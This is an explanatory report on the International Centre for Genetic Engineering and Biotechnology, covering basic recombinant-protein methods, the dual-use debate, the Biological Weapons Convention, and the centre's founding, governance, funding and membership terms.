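# The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology as a model for sharing dual-use technology

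## What is the ICGEB, and why is the biotechnology it teaches called dual-use?

The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB) is an intergovernmental organisation that does life science research, trains scientists, mostly from developing countries, and passes production methods to industry. It began in 1983 as a project of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and became autonomous in 1994. Its laboratories, called Components, are in Trieste, New Delhi and Cape Town. In May 2026 its governors voted to start looking for a Latin American site, according to WindPress' *Landmark Board Session Highlights Scientific Growth and Global Expansion*. It then had 69 Member States, according to ICGEB's *Global Leadership in Biotechnology* (2026), and ICGEB counts another 18 countries that have signed its Statutes or await full membership. China, India,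 Brazil, Russia and Iran are members, but the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan are not. The three sites host more than 600 researchers, according to SiS FVG's *Centro Internazionale di Ingegneria Genetica e Biotecnologie*, a profile with 2023 activity figures from the Trieste region's research network. Italy was paying about €10.2 million a year in 2022, according to Camera dei deputati's *Accordo tra il Governo della Repubblica italiana e il Centro internazionale* (2022), and external funding passed €13.2 million in 2025. Together these sums suggest a yearly income above €20 million, which is modest for an organisation with laboratories on three continents.

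### How genetic engineering works

Genetic engineering changes what a cell makes by changing its DNA. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, and a gene is a stretch of the chain in which the order of the units determines the make-up of a protein. Proteins perform most of the functions of a living body, from digesting food to carrying oxygen in the blood. Almost all organisms translate genes into proteins by the same code, so a bacterium that receives a human gene can build the human protein.

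One example is the drug filgrastim, which the centre used in its teaching in November 2026. Filgrastim is a manufactured version of a human protein that prompts the bone marrow to produce white blood cells. Doctors give it to patients whose chemotherapy has left them vulnerable to infection.

To make such a drug, a technician starts with a copy of the human gene. Restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria evolved as a defence against viruses, cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs, so the technician can choose where to cut by choosing the enzyme. The technician trims the gene with one of these enzymes and uses the same enzyme to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that many bacteria carry alongside their main chromosome. The cut ends of the gene and plasmid then fit together, and a second enzyme, ligase, joins them. The plasmid has a promoter just ahead of the gene. This is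 a stretch of DNA where the cell's machinery starts to read, and the gene would have no effect without it.

The technician then briefly shocks the bacteria with heat or electricity, which makes their outer layers leaky and lets a small share of the cells take in the ring. The ring also carries a gene that protects cells against an antibiotic, so adding that antibiotic to the dish kills the cells without the ring. The survivors copy the ring each time they divide, so a single altered cell can have billions of descendants within a day or so, all able to make the protein.

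The remaining work is manufacturing. The cells grow in a fermenter, a tank that keeps temperature, acidity and oxygen steady, and staff then separate one protein from everything else in the bacteria. These later stages filled the practical week in ICGEB's *Training for African vaccine manufacturing* (2026). Ten professionals took five weeks of online classes on topics such as licensing, quality rules and risk analysis, then spent 16 to 20 November in Trieste. They prepared a fermenter and seeded it with cells, recovered material from the cultures, tested for leftover bacterial DNA and analysed the resulting proteins. They practised on filgrastim, but the course taught how to move a manufacturing process from one plant to another, so that African firms can make their own vaccines.

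Insulin has the same history on a larger scale. Until the 1980s, people with diabetes depended on insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Most insulin now comes from bacteria or yeast that carry the human insulin gene. According to SiS FVG, the centre's more than 80 agreements with industrial partners have helped companies produce engineered medicines, including insulin.

### Why the same skills raise concern

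These steps depend very little on the protein being a medicine. Restriction enzymes cut any DNA that contains the right sequence. A fermenter can grow dangerous microbes as well as harmless ones. Some toxins are proteins, so the general methods for purifying proteins apply to them too. In research, too, a scientist who wants to design a vaccine has to learn how a microbe causes disease, and that understanding could in principle help someone who wanted to cause the disease.

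This is why the biotechnology is called dual-use, a label for knowledge, materials or tools that serve peaceful purposes and could also be used to do harm. Read literally, the label also covers fertiliser and kitchen knives, so calling a course dual-use does not settle whether anyone should teach it. That depends more on how much closer the course brings a person to doing serious harm, and how much good everyone else who takes it can do with the training. The filgrastim course looks easy to defend on both counts, since the product is a well-known medicine and the techniques are standard across the industry. A long stay in a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses is harder to defend, though it may also be the training that a country without virologists most needs.

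The centre's focus on capacity building makes the dual-use problem harder. Capacity building means giving people and institutions the lasting skills, equipment and rules to do something for themselves. For one project on rapid virus tests, the centre sent African laboratories free kits and tutorials on how to extract and detect viral RNA, the genetic material of many viruses. The partners went on to test 1,500 patients in Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria, according to slides that ICGEB presented in 2023. People who learned to extract RNA keep the skill after the kits run out, and can teach it to colleagues who have had no contact with the centre. This makes capacity building more attractive than aid in kind, but it also worries sceptics, because an exporter can stop shipping machines to a government that turns hostile but can't take back a skill.

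### Accident and misuse

Biology can do harm by accident or by intent, and the two call for different remedies. Biosafety is the prevention of accidental harm from organisms, in the laboratory or after release into the environment. Biosecurity is the prevention of the theft, diversion or deliberate misuse of organisms, toxins and related knowledge. A programme can be excellent at biosafety and contribute almost nothing to biosecurity. The words are easy to confuse, and Italian and Spanish often use one word for both. Farmers and customs officers also use "biosecurity" for keeping pests and animal diseases out of a country, a sense not meant here.

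Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, and level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in. Trieste has a new level 3 laboratory, which an Indian government minister toured in November 2026 (ICGEB, 2026). In a typical level 3 laboratory, fans keep the air pressure below that of the corridor so that air flows in when a door opens, filters clean the air on its way out, and staff open samples only inside ventilated cabinets. These measures protect the staff and the town outside against a spill, but they do not stop a researcher with a valid pass from taking a sample home. Locked doors and good records of who worked where help with both problems.

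The rules for releasing organisms outdoors similarly do not help regulators notice someone who intends harm, even when every crop is assessed flawlessly. Before a company plants a genetically modified organism (GMO), meaning one whose genetic material has been altered by laboratory methods, most regulators want an environmental risk assessment, which is a structured estimate of what harm the organism could do and how likely that harm is. For a maize plant that makes its own insecticide, assessors would ask whether the pollen could reach wild relatives and whether harmless insects would die along with the pests. The procedure works because applicants supply data to get a licence, but a person who meant to cause damage would not apply for one.

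Security measures also do not guarantee safety. Background checks and a strict inventory make theft harder, but they will not stop a tired technician from pricking a finger. The two aims sometimes conflict. For safety, a laboratory should post on its door which microbes are inside so that firefighters know the hazards, but a security officer might prefer to keep that information from passers-by.

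Biosafety training makes people better at handling dangerous organisms without hurting themselves, a skill that a malicious person would also need. It is still worth teaching, because accidents are a risk in every laboratory and malice in very few. But a long record of safety courses is weak evidence about misuse, and the centre's work on accidents and its work on misuse need to be assessed separately.

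### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans and promises

The main law on deliberate misuse by states is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and has been in force since 1975. Under Article I, the parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile ends. Article III prohibits passing any of these to anyone else, or helping any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them.

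The ban depends on what a microbe is meant for, and its type and quantity are clues to that purpose. A laboratory may lawfully keep a dangerous bacterium to develop a vaccine, but keeping the same culture would be a breach if the government meant it for a weapon. The drafters had good reason not to list forbidden microbes, because a fixed list would go out of date and would outlaw a good deal of medicine. As a result, an outsider cannot tell whether a country complies just by looking at what it owns.

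In return, Article X commits the parties to help bring about the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful work with biological agents and toxins, and gives each of them the "right" to take part in it. Parties "in a position to do so" must also cooperate, individually or with other states or international organisations, in developing and applying biology to prevent disease and for other peaceful purposes. The article's second paragraph requires the parties to implement the treaty in a way that avoids hampering their economic or technological development.

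Article X is strongly worded but includes no means of enforcement. It sets no sum of money, creates no fund, and gives no one the job of deciding whether a given exchange was the "fullest possible". A government that is denied an export licence for a fermenter can cite the word "right", while the government that denied it can cite "peaceful" and Article III and reply that it owes nothing where it doubts the purpose. The parties have argued over this for decades.

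ICGEB is plainly the sort of international organisation through which a party to the treaty could keep the promise in Article X, and it has presented itself that way, though it is not an organ of the treaty. In 2023 slides, it advertised a fellowship for early-career African women scientists, run with Italy's foreign ministry, whose stated aim is to improve the implementation of Article X. A later call for applications (ICGEB, 2026) offers scientists from eight countries, including Kazakhstan, Mongolia and Ukraine, short stays in its laboratories to train in the life sciences and in detecting and responding to biological threats. The United Kingdom, which is not a member of ICGEB, shares the cost.

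The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspection system. Nuclear cooperation usually comes with safeguards, binding promises of peaceful use that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check on site, and the chemical weapons treaty has its own inspectorate. Under the BWC, a party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Implementation Support Unit (ISU), the treaty's small UN secretariat, collects the reports that governments choose to send in but has no power to verify them. Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

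Biological weapons programmes are hard to detect, partly for physical reasons. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but a stock of microbes can be regrown from a sample so small that they wouldn't notice its loss. A vaccine plant also has many of the same tanks and pipes as a weapons plant. Relying on countries' promises is risky too. The Soviet Union was among the first parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it built a vast secret weapons programme, much of it hidden behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the breach in 1992.

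ICGEB therefore teaches in a field where governments have promised to share what they know, but no inspector checks how that knowledge is later used. Many developing countries want the promise kept, because they renounced a class of weapons and regard access to vaccines, medicines and better crops as what they are due in return. Others worry that, without inspection, each new laboratory adds to the number of people who could do harm, some of them in states whose compliance nobody can verify. Both concerns are reasonable, and they conflict only if techniques spread without safe practices and rules. If students also took home habits of safe and lawful work, and their governments adopted rules to match, wider access might add much less risk than the second group fears. ICGEB has been working at this for four decades. Can one institution spread both a technology and the norms for using it safely,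 and does the evidence show that ICGEB has done so?

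## Why was the centre founded, and why was it split between Trieste and New Delhi?

UNIDO promoted the centre because its officials expected genetic engineering to reach poor countries late, and in forms designed for rich ones. In a memorandum for a meeting of scientists in Vienna in February 1981, UNIDO observed that new technologies usually came to poor countries from rich countries that had already adapted them to their own needs. The agency wanted to know whether developing countries could take up genetic engineering directly. The meeting recommended an international centre, and between August and October six experts toured 16 countries to see who wanted it. Carl-Göran Hedén, a microbiologist from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, led the group, which included Herbert Boyer of the University of California, one of the inventors of gene splicing.

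According to the experts' report, UNIDO's *The Establishment of an International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB)* (1981), they met almost a hundred officials and scientists, whose interests varied widely. Foot-and-mouth disease was costing Argentina about $2 billion a year, and bacteria could now make the part of the virus needed for a vaccine. Brazil wanted better microbes for producing industrial alcohol, and Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had an obvious interest in microbes that help recover oil or clean up spills. Tanzania had more use for small-scale ways of making fuel, food and fertiliser.

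The group gave two economic reasons for acting together. Companies were already keeping results to themselves, and the experts feared that this trend towards "secrecy and monopoly" would make the technology expensive and hard to get. They also expected companies to neglect products that only poor countries needed, for lack of a market. The second reason has held up better, because patents expire and techniques become known, but companies still have little to gain from treating diseases whose sufferers cannot pay.

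Hedén would have liked a counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Using a West German laboratory with 249 staff as a guide, the experts estimated that a centre of that size would cost at least $50 million to build and about $15 million a year to run. They settled on a smaller centre that they thought governments would pay for, with $9.5 million for equipment and $29 million for running costs over five years, plus the cost of land and buildings. In that time, about 30 scientists would do research and train 100 people at the centre, which would also arrange training elsewhere for another 300.

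### A laboratory or a network?

Governments discussed the proposal in Belgrade from 13 to 17 December 1982. Twenty-eight countries sent delegations and seven more sent observers, according to UNIDO's *High-level Meeting on the Establishment of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering* (1983). They agreed that developing countries needed help with biotechnology, but some doubted that this required a new laboratory. France wanted a "light body" to coordinate the work national institutes were already doing. The Netherlands supported a centre but thought the plan too ambitious, and asked for more training and information, less fundamental research and a lower cost.

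The experts had answered this a year earlier. A network can only connect existing laboratories, and many developing countries had none. The laboratories that did exist mostly covered a single discipline, whereas an engineered vaccine needs virologists, geneticists and people who can run a fermenter, preferably in the same building. Many delegations at Belgrade agreed that only a full-sized centre would bring enough expertise together.

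Abdus Salam, the Pakistani physicist and Nobel laureate, made a broader case for the centre. He directed the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, which gave scientists from poor countries a place to work alongside leading researchers. Salam predicted that the twenty-first century would be the century of applied biology, above all for the developing world. He argued that imported technology would not last in a country that lacked the science behind it, so the two had to be transferred together. He also argued that scientists from the third world could do advanced research and learn techniques unavailable at home only at an international centre, and that they could contribute there on equal terms. The expense was very small compared with what governments spent on defence.

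Salam's own centre was good evidence that such a place could attract people, but weaker evidence that they could continue their work after returning home. A theoretical physicist can work at home with a library and a blackboard, but a molecular biologist needs a continuing supply of enzymes. The experts had recognised this problem and proposed that the centre help laboratories in developing countries obtain such materials. They also suggested that each trainee's government promise beforehand to provide proper facilities for the work back home.

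The meeting endorsed both designs. There would be a central laboratory "of high excellence" and a network of affiliated centres, each with its own speciality. Host countries would pay most of the costs of the affiliated centres.

### The contest to host it

Some delegations at Belgrade wanted the centre to be in a developing country on principle. They feared that a centre in a rich country would drift from its purpose, and they pointed out that developing countries had greater need and a richer stock of plants and microbes to study. Others stressed that first-rate scientists would come only to a place with good laboratories and pleasant living conditions. The meeting described a developing country as "most desirable", provided that it could meet UNIDO's conditions and attract scientists, a proviso that later proved very important.

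Belgium, India, Thailand, Canada, Cuba and Pakistan offered to host the centre. Belgium had the most detailed plan, which it valued at up to $18.8 million over five years, and said it could open the centre within a month or two. It also wanted guarantees that others would cover the running costs. Canada estimated that the whole project would need $75–100 million over the same period, but it did not return UNIDO's questionnaire. Italy returned the questionnaire, although it had only sent an observer to Belgrade.

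A Selected Committee of eight scientists then spent five to ten working days in each candidate country. Governments on four continents had nominated seven of the scientists, and UNIDO the eighth. The table gives the offers and the committee's judgements from UNIDO's *Report of the Selected Committee* (1983), with capital and running costs combined where a country offered both.

| Proposed host | Value of the offer | Form | Judgement |
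|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium: Wallonia | $18.8 million | Buildings, staff, and equipment from Belgian suppliers | Belgium suitable, but Brussels a better site |
| Belgium: Brussels and Flanders | $9.5 million, with $27 million more requested from the national government | Land, buildings, equipment, housing for researchers | Best scientific surroundings of all |
| Italy: Trieste | $19.5 million | Money for use as the centre's needs required | Suitable |
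| Thailand: near Bangkok | $6.0 million | Local currency | Suitable |
| India: Gurgaon, near New Delhi | $30.6 million | Mostly in kind | Too early |
| Pakistan: Lahore | $25.4 million | In kind | Unsuitable at present |
| Cuba: Havana | $8.5 million | Local currency | Unsuitable at present |

The committee turned down the two countries whose offers had the highest face value. It did not judge offers by their totals, since governments could still negotiate them, and it was wary of gifts in kind. Most of the spending on equipment, salaries and research materials, some $45 million over five years, would have to be in foreign currency. Italian money could cover this spending, unlike the land offered in Lahore.

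The committee judged each site mainly by whether about 50 scientists of international standing would agree to work there. Brussels met this test most easily, with some of the world's best research on plant genes and tropical parasites within 50 kilometres, but the Belgian regions had failed to agree on a single bid. Trieste's scientific surroundings were only adequate, and the nearest active genetic engineering group was 400 kilometres away in Pavia. Its advantage was that it already hosted Salam's physicists and had strong local support for hosting the biologists too. Bangkok had a good but small core of researchers. India had excellent molecular biology in Bangalore, but the committee found little around New Delhi. It also thought India's import procedures were too slow for a laboratory that needed fresh enzymes and radioactive chemicals.

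One objection to this test is that a country with enough molecular biologists to satisfy the committee needed the centre less than a country without them. The committee admitted that its criteria were "unusually stringent", but its reasoning is hard to dismiss, because trainees would have gained little from a laboratory that could not recruit good teachers. Thailand's success showed that a developing country could meet the criteria.

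### How two sites won the vote

According to Okruszek (1997), ministers met in Madrid in September 1983, and 26 countries signed the Statutes, the centre's founding treaty. The ministers could not agree where to put the centre, so they told a Preparatory Committee to consider dividing it among "different locations and components". In November the committee agreed by consensus to pursue a centre with several sites. Seven governments, including new bidders, were still competing to host the centre. Spain had offered $15 million at the Madrid meeting, and Tunisia raised its bid to about $27 million.

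In January 1984 a group of countries forced the committee to vote on a proposal for just two laboratories, in Trieste and New Delhi. Several delegations left before the vote. In protest letters included in UNIDO's *Conclusions of the Preparatory Committee* (1984), Thailand complained that nobody had applied any scientific criteria to the choice, and Tunisia called the proceedings a "chain of 'aberrations'". Spain objected that some delegations had included no scientists, although the Madrid resolution had stated a preference for representatives with a relevant background.

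The resolution gave no reason for choosing the two cities. The most likely explanation is political. Italy had a convertible currency and a record of hosting Salam's centre in Trieste, and India met the demand for a site in the developing world. As consolation, unsuccessful bidders that had made generous offers would get particular consideration as Affiliated Centres, which were national laboratories linked to the centre but not run by it. After three years, the governors could turn some of these into full Components.

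When governments reconvened in Vienna on 3 April, UNIDO's executive director, Abd-El Rahman Khane, told them that the centre had to start before August if the agency was to win support for similar ventures in other technologies, according to UNIDO's *Plenipotentiary Meeting on the Establishment of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering* (1984). Italy rejected Khane's compromise on the location. Spain's observer recalled having been ready to accept an administrative centre in Trieste with links to laboratories elsewhere. As a last resort, the Italian delegate asked for a vote on the January text, "without any enthusiasm".

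Thirteen of the 25 countries present voted in favour. Egypt, Pakistan and Sudan voted against, Iraq and Nigeria abstained, and seven took no part, among them China, Indonesia and Thailand. Pakistan said it objected to how the others had reached the decision, not to either city. Egypt questioned whether the decision was legal, because only 12 delegations had formal powers to bind their governments. The chairman replied that delegates could express a view without such powers. He left the signing of the binding document, a short protocol on the location, to delegates who had them. Ten countries signed it.

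The vote settled the question, but Tunisia withdrew its offer, and Spain had already warned that it might cut its contribution to a symbolic sum and build a national centre instead. The two bids nominally totalled about $42 million, more than the experts' original estimate for the centre's first five years. Much of that money, however, depended on the bidders getting a laboratory. Splitting the centre between two sites already weakened the case its supporters had made at Belgrade for concentrating expertise, and splitting it among six or seven would have given up that concentration.

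### Which scientific powers stayed away

The United States and Japan, then the leaders in commercial biotechnology along with western Europe, did not attend the meetings in Belgrade or Vienna. Neither government gave the meetings a reason for staying away, although the experts had visited the State Department and other Washington offices in 1981. Britain, West Germany and France were represented in Belgrade but not in Vienna. Britain's observers said they could not exclude some form of cooperation and wished to be associated with further work. West Germany's observer could not join the consensus, and his government explained only that it had not been a full participant. France took part in the Belgrade meeting, and afterwards repeated its preference for a lighter organisation and wrote that it could not entirely rule out joining later.

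Some of the people the experts consulted in 1981 had doubted that countries could cooperate in a field where they also expected to compete. Commercial rivalry may therefore have put off some of the absent governments, though none of them said so at Belgrade. But Cetus, a Californian biotechnology firm, told the meeting that industry strongly endorsed the centre, and even thought it should be larger and better funded.

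The objections on record concern cost and design. None of these governments gave weapons as a reason, and there is no sign at Belgrade or Vienna that fear of proliferation kept the major powers out.

American scientists, unlike their government, were involved throughout. Four of the six experts worked at American institutions. Burke Zimmerman, who attended the Belgrade meeting for Cetus, became the first project leader. His successor came from the University of Illinois, and the first director in New Delhi came from the University of California. The centre probably lost more in money and political influence than in expertise because of the governments that did not take part.

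### Safety and weapons in the founding papers

The clearest warning in the early papers is in the memorandum of February 1981. In it, UNIDO quoted a 1979 United Nations conference that had urged countries to pursue new technologies while weighing the risks to health and the environment "and preventing their misuse". UNIDO added that possible adverse effects needed study, but its programme for the meeting covered scientific advances, commercial uses and the proposed research centre, with no item on these effects or on misuse.

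The experts' report of 1981 made one concrete provision for safety, a P-3 laboratory, roughly equivalent to biosafety level 3 today. The budget set aside $150,000 out of $9.5 million for this laboratory and the department's basic equipment together. The report proposed no safety officer, training course or review committee. It did not discuss deliberate misuse, and although it proposed that the centre help supply laboratories abroad with enzymes for cutting and joining DNA, it suggested no check on who received them.

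Safety then almost disappeared from the planning. UNIDO's *Considerations Related to the Location of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering* (1982) specified a greenhouse, a pilot plant and a cafeteria, but no containment laboratory. The Belgrade report does not mention laboratory accidents or weapons. The Selected Committee judged each bid under six headings, from finance to social life, none of which concerned safety or national rules on genetic engineering. The eleven items in UNIDO's *Provisional Agenda* (1983) for the Madrid meeting did not include safety either. UNIDO's voluntary code on releasing GMOs did not appear until the early 1990s.

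The silence on weapons is more striking given who was involved. The Soviet observer in Vienna supported the New Delhi site while his government was running Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme. Pakistan's bid had the backing of its Atomic Energy Commission, which was working on nuclear weapons at the time. The Selected Committee praised the commission's laboratory at Faisalabad as a model for Pakistani science. The laboratory did agricultural research and may well have deserved the praise, but a committee concerned with security would at least have mentioned the connection.

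This was partly the habit of the time. Biologists had argued through the 1970s about whether altered bacteria might escape, but when they met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions, they left biological weapons off the agenda. Many people thought the Biological Weapons Convention had settled the matter. UNIDO was an agency for industrial development, and its officials worried that poor countries would get too little biotechnology. The governments that might have worried about those countries getting too much were mostly absent.

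### The sites since 1984

The Trieste laboratory opened in 1987 with 900 square metres of laboratories and offices, less than a tenth of the floor space that UNIDO had planned for the main building alone. Bono reported in *UN Opens Trieste Biotech Lab* that both the money and the senior staff were still uncertain. Zimmerman had left abruptly two years before. Each site was to have 30 scientists, 20 postdoctoral researchers and 40 technicians. The experts of 1981 had wanted 30 scientists for the entire centre, so the split had in effect doubled the project, and none of the richest countries was helping to pay for it.

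The New Delhi Component followed in 1988. The Selected Committee had doubted that enough good scientists would come to India. The Component has survived for almost four decades, which suggests that the committee was too pessimistic, though Indian biology also grew a great deal in that time. The centre remained a UNIDO project until its Statutes took effect on 3 February 1994, the date given in the United Nations' *Protocol of the Reconvened Plenipotentiary Meeting* (1984). That was more than ten years after the signing in Madrid.

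The disappointed bidders gained little from the promise that Affiliated Centres might become Components after three years. The third Component opened in 2007 in Cape Town, and South Africa had not attended the Belgrade or Vienna meetings. Apart from Italy and India, no country that bid in the 1980s has become a host. Latin America may host the next Component, since the governors voted in May 2026 to seek a site there, more than 43 years after Cuba first offered land in Havana.

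## How do member states govern and pay for it, and what must they promise?

ICGEB still operates under the treaty that governments signed in Madrid in 1983, the United Nations' *Statutes of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology* (1983). Most of its 23 articles cover who decides, who pays and what legal protection the centre has, and they require very little of the countries that join.

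### Who decides

Each Member State appoints one person to the Board of Governors, which normally meets once a year. The Board sets general policy, admits new members, and approves the work programme and the budget. The head of UNIDO also has a seat, but no vote. The governors try to reach consensus and vote if they can't. Each governor has one vote, however much their country pays, and most decisions need only a simple majority of those voting. Choosing the Director and approving the work programme and the budget require a two-thirds majority.

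If all 69 members vote, a budget therefore needs 46 votes. Italy, India and South Africa, which host the laboratories, have one vote each. The 24 African members could block a budget if they voted together, because the other 45 would be one vote short. A majority of members makes a quorum, so at a meeting of 35 governors, 24 votes could pass a budget for all 69. In practice, the Board seems to be more harmonious and better attended than in these scenarios. Representatives of 57 Member States took part in 2024, according to ICGEB's *Science for Development* (2024), and the decision in May 2026 to seek a Latin American site was unanimous.

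Most of the governors listed in ICGEB's *Member States* are scientists or science officials. China's governor heads the national centre for biotechnology development, and Iran's heads the national institute of genetic engineering. Several, including those of Bangladesh, Pakistan and Tunisia, run institutes that are Affiliated Centres, so their own laboratories may benefit from the programme they help to decide on. A few governors are diplomats, but none is from a defence ministry.

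The Director, now called the Director-General, serves for five years and can serve one more term. Neither the Director nor the staff may seek or accept instructions from any government, and each member state promises not to try to influence them. Italy pays for much of the laboratory in Trieste, but an Italian minister who disliked a project there would still have to persuade the Board.

A Council of Scientific Advisers, elected by the Board, examines the programme and budget before the governors see them. It also approves the safety regulations for the centre's research. This is the only provision on safety in the Statutes, and it gives governments no vote. The Council's scientists are the people most likely to understand the hazards, but they also advise the centre on what research to pursue. They have little time for either job. At the April 2026 session, members spent one day on talks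 and posters by Trieste's researchers and a second on a general review of all three sites (ICGEB, 2026). That schedule is normal for a scientific advisory board but would be very light for a safety regulator.

The Council now has fifteen members, although the Statutes allow only ten. The governors agreed to the increase in December 1996, in the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 6 (6) and 7 (1) of the Statutes* (1996). Ten members were to come from Member States, including one from each host, and five could come from anywhere, which allowed the centre to use American or British scientists without their governments having joined. An amendment takes effect only for the members that ratify it. ECOLEX, a database of environmental law, lists only four that have ratified this one (Cameroon, Croatia, Liberia and Venezuela) and gives no date of entry into force. Nobody is likely to object to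 an informal change in the number of advisers, but a new duty on members would need the approval of two-thirds of all members, and any government that disliked it could choose not to ratify.

### Who pays

For the first five years, members were to pay whatever they had pledged. After that, the Board could set each member's contribution by a formula that took account of its share of the United Nations budget. Trinidad and Tobago entered a reservation refusing any obligation to pay until governments had chosen a host and the cost was clear. The Board adopted a scale at its third session, in December 1996, and all members have contributed under it since 1999, according to UNOSSC's *26th session of the ICGEB Board of Governors* (2020), a notice from the UN office for cooperation among developing countries. At the 1996 session, the governors also adopted an amendment to Article 6 under which a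 member that owed more than a year's contribution would lose its vote, unless the Board accepted that the cause was beyond the member's control.

The current scale is not in the Statutes or in ICGEB's *Financial Regulations of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology* (2015), and neither document gives any country's bill. The Board's decisions, where the scale would normally appear, were available only on request in 2020. The principle is easy to illustrate with invented figures. Suppose that the scale follows the UN's exactly, that the members must raise €3 million between them, and that together they pay 30% of the UN budget. A country that pays 0.03% of the UN budget would then owe a thousandth of the total:

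€3,000,000 × (0.03 ÷ 30) = €3,000

The UN charges the least developed countries no more than 0.01% of its budget. The same cap at the Centre would be €1,000, and the Statutes let the Board offer these countries easier terms. Actual contributions may be quite different, since the Board could set a minimum payment or charge the largest economies less than their UN share. But most members would pay very little under any scale close to the UN's.

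The hosts pay much more. Under the Statutes, a host provides land, buildings and equipment, and helps with running costs "in the initial years". Italy is still paying almost four decades after the Trieste laboratory opened. In its 2021 host agreement, it promises €10 million a year and free use of about 8,000 square metres of buildings, according to L'Indipendente's *Il governo concede l'immunità e l'inviolabilità al bio-laboratorio di Trieste* (2022), a critical article in an Italian online newspaper. Senato della Repubblica's *Ratifica ed esecuzione dell'Accordo tra il Governo della Repubblica italiana* (2022), the bill to ratify the agreement, also set aside state money for major repairs: €2.62 million in 2022 and €620,000 a year from 2023.

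Italy's share of the centre's income can only be estimated. It would be about 43% if Italy's €10 million and the €13.2 million of external funding in 2025 were the only income. Contributions from India, South Africa and the ordinary members lower that share, but some of the external money may itself be Italian, which would raise it. Less information is available about what India and South Africa contribute as hosts. The Financial Regulations provide for regular contributions from all three hosts but do not give amounts, and in May 2026 ICGEB credited Italy and India with "sustained investment" without giving a sum. A cash figure might understate what India provides, since its original offer was mostly in kind.

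The centre's budget has a regular and a supplementary part. The regular budget pays for the approved programme, mainly from members' and hosts' contributions. It is divided into core work, for which funding is secured or very likely, and additional work that goes ahead only if funding arrives. The supplementary budget pays for technical cooperation from voluntary contributions, which donors can tie to a particular activity. The Board decides whether the centre may accept these contributions, and their purpose must be consistent with the centre's policies.

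Donors do not have to be members, so Britain, which has no vote, can share the cost of fellowships on detecting and responding to biological threats. This lets governments that worry about misuse pay for training against it, and gives the centre money that its members might not have provided. But such work may stop when the donor loses interest, and so may much of the centre's other work, now that external funding exceeds what Italy pays.

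The checks on spending are fairly strict. The external auditor must be a Member State's auditor-general or hold an equivalent office, and reports to the Board through the Council. The internal auditor is less independent, because the Director-General appoints and can dismiss the auditor, and decides whether to accept the findings. Each site must also count its supplies and equipment at least once a year, and staff must sign for laptops. These rules are meant to protect the centre's property, but a reliable inventory is also useful for biosecurity.

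### Joining and leaving

The centre had 35 full members when the Statutes took effect in 1994 and now has 69. ICGEB counts 24 in Africa, 13 in Europe, 9 in Asia, 9 in the Middle East, 8 in South America and 6 in Central America and the Caribbean. Another eight countries have signed the Statutes but not ratified them, including Spain and Thailand, which both signed in Madrid in 1983 while hoping to host the centre. Ten more countries await full membership, including Georgia, Nepal, the Philippines and Ukraine.

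A country that never signed the Statutes has to ask the Board for admission. If the Board agrees, the country deposits a document of accession with the UN Secretary-General and becomes a member 30 days later. The Statutes set no conditions for the Board to apply, and admission needs only a simple majority, which is less than a budget requires. In May 2026 the Board welcomed Mozambique, Nicaragua, Tajikistan, Uganda and Uzbekistan into the accession process, according to WindPress, and Botswana, Ghana and Togo reported on their own progress. The main attraction of membership is that only members' nationals are normally eligible for the centre's grants and training.

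A member can leave after five years, with a year's written notice. Poland left in 2017 and Bhutan in 2020, according to the United Nations' list of parties to the treaty. Brazil gave notice in May 2001 but withdrew the notice a year later, five days before its departure would have taken effect. The members cannot expel a member, because the Statutes contain no procedure for it. The only penalty the governors have tried to add is taking away a member's vote for unpaid contributions.

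### What the members promise

The founders wrote peaceful use into the treaty, in at least one place at a late stage. The preamble to UNIDO's *Draft Statutes of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology*, from August 1983, opened with the need for "applying genetic engineering and biotechnology for the benefit of mankind". By the signing in September, this had become the need for "developing and applying peaceful uses" of them. Article 2 lists promoting international cooperation in such peaceful uses as the centre's first objective. Article 14 requires the centre to use its patents and other rights to promote biotechnology "for peaceful purposes", mainly in the interest of developing countries.

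These passages describe the centre's aims and how it must use its own property. The Statutes contain no promise by Member States to use what their scientists learn only for peaceful ends. Members agree to help finance the centre, respect the independence of its staff, and grant it legal privileges. They also agree to let trainees enter and leave their territory as the training requires, and to issue any visas promptly and free of charge. That last promise is very helpful to a young scientist from a poor country, but it also puts pressure on host governments to complete the visa check quickly, and that check is one of the few points at which they could look into who is coming.

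No article of the Statutes requires a member to belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, have a biosafety law, report on how it uses its training, or accept inspections. The Board has not treated belonging to the Convention as an unwritten condition either. Iraq ratified the Statutes in 1985 and the Convention only in 1991. Egypt became a party to the Statutes in 1987 and Syria in 2001, and each had signed but not ratified the Convention at the time. Eritrea acceded to the Statutes in 2010 without having signed the Convention.

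There is a reasonable case for having left these things out. Most members are already bound by the Convention, and a second promise of good behaviour, with no inspectors to check it, would have added little. The founders wanted to widen access to biotechnology, and many of the governments they hoped to attract would have resented conditions that laboratories in rich countries did not face. But a promise in the Statutes would have mattered for members outside the Convention. A written undertaking, of the kind usual in nuclear cooperation, would also have given the Board grounds to act on evidence of misuse.

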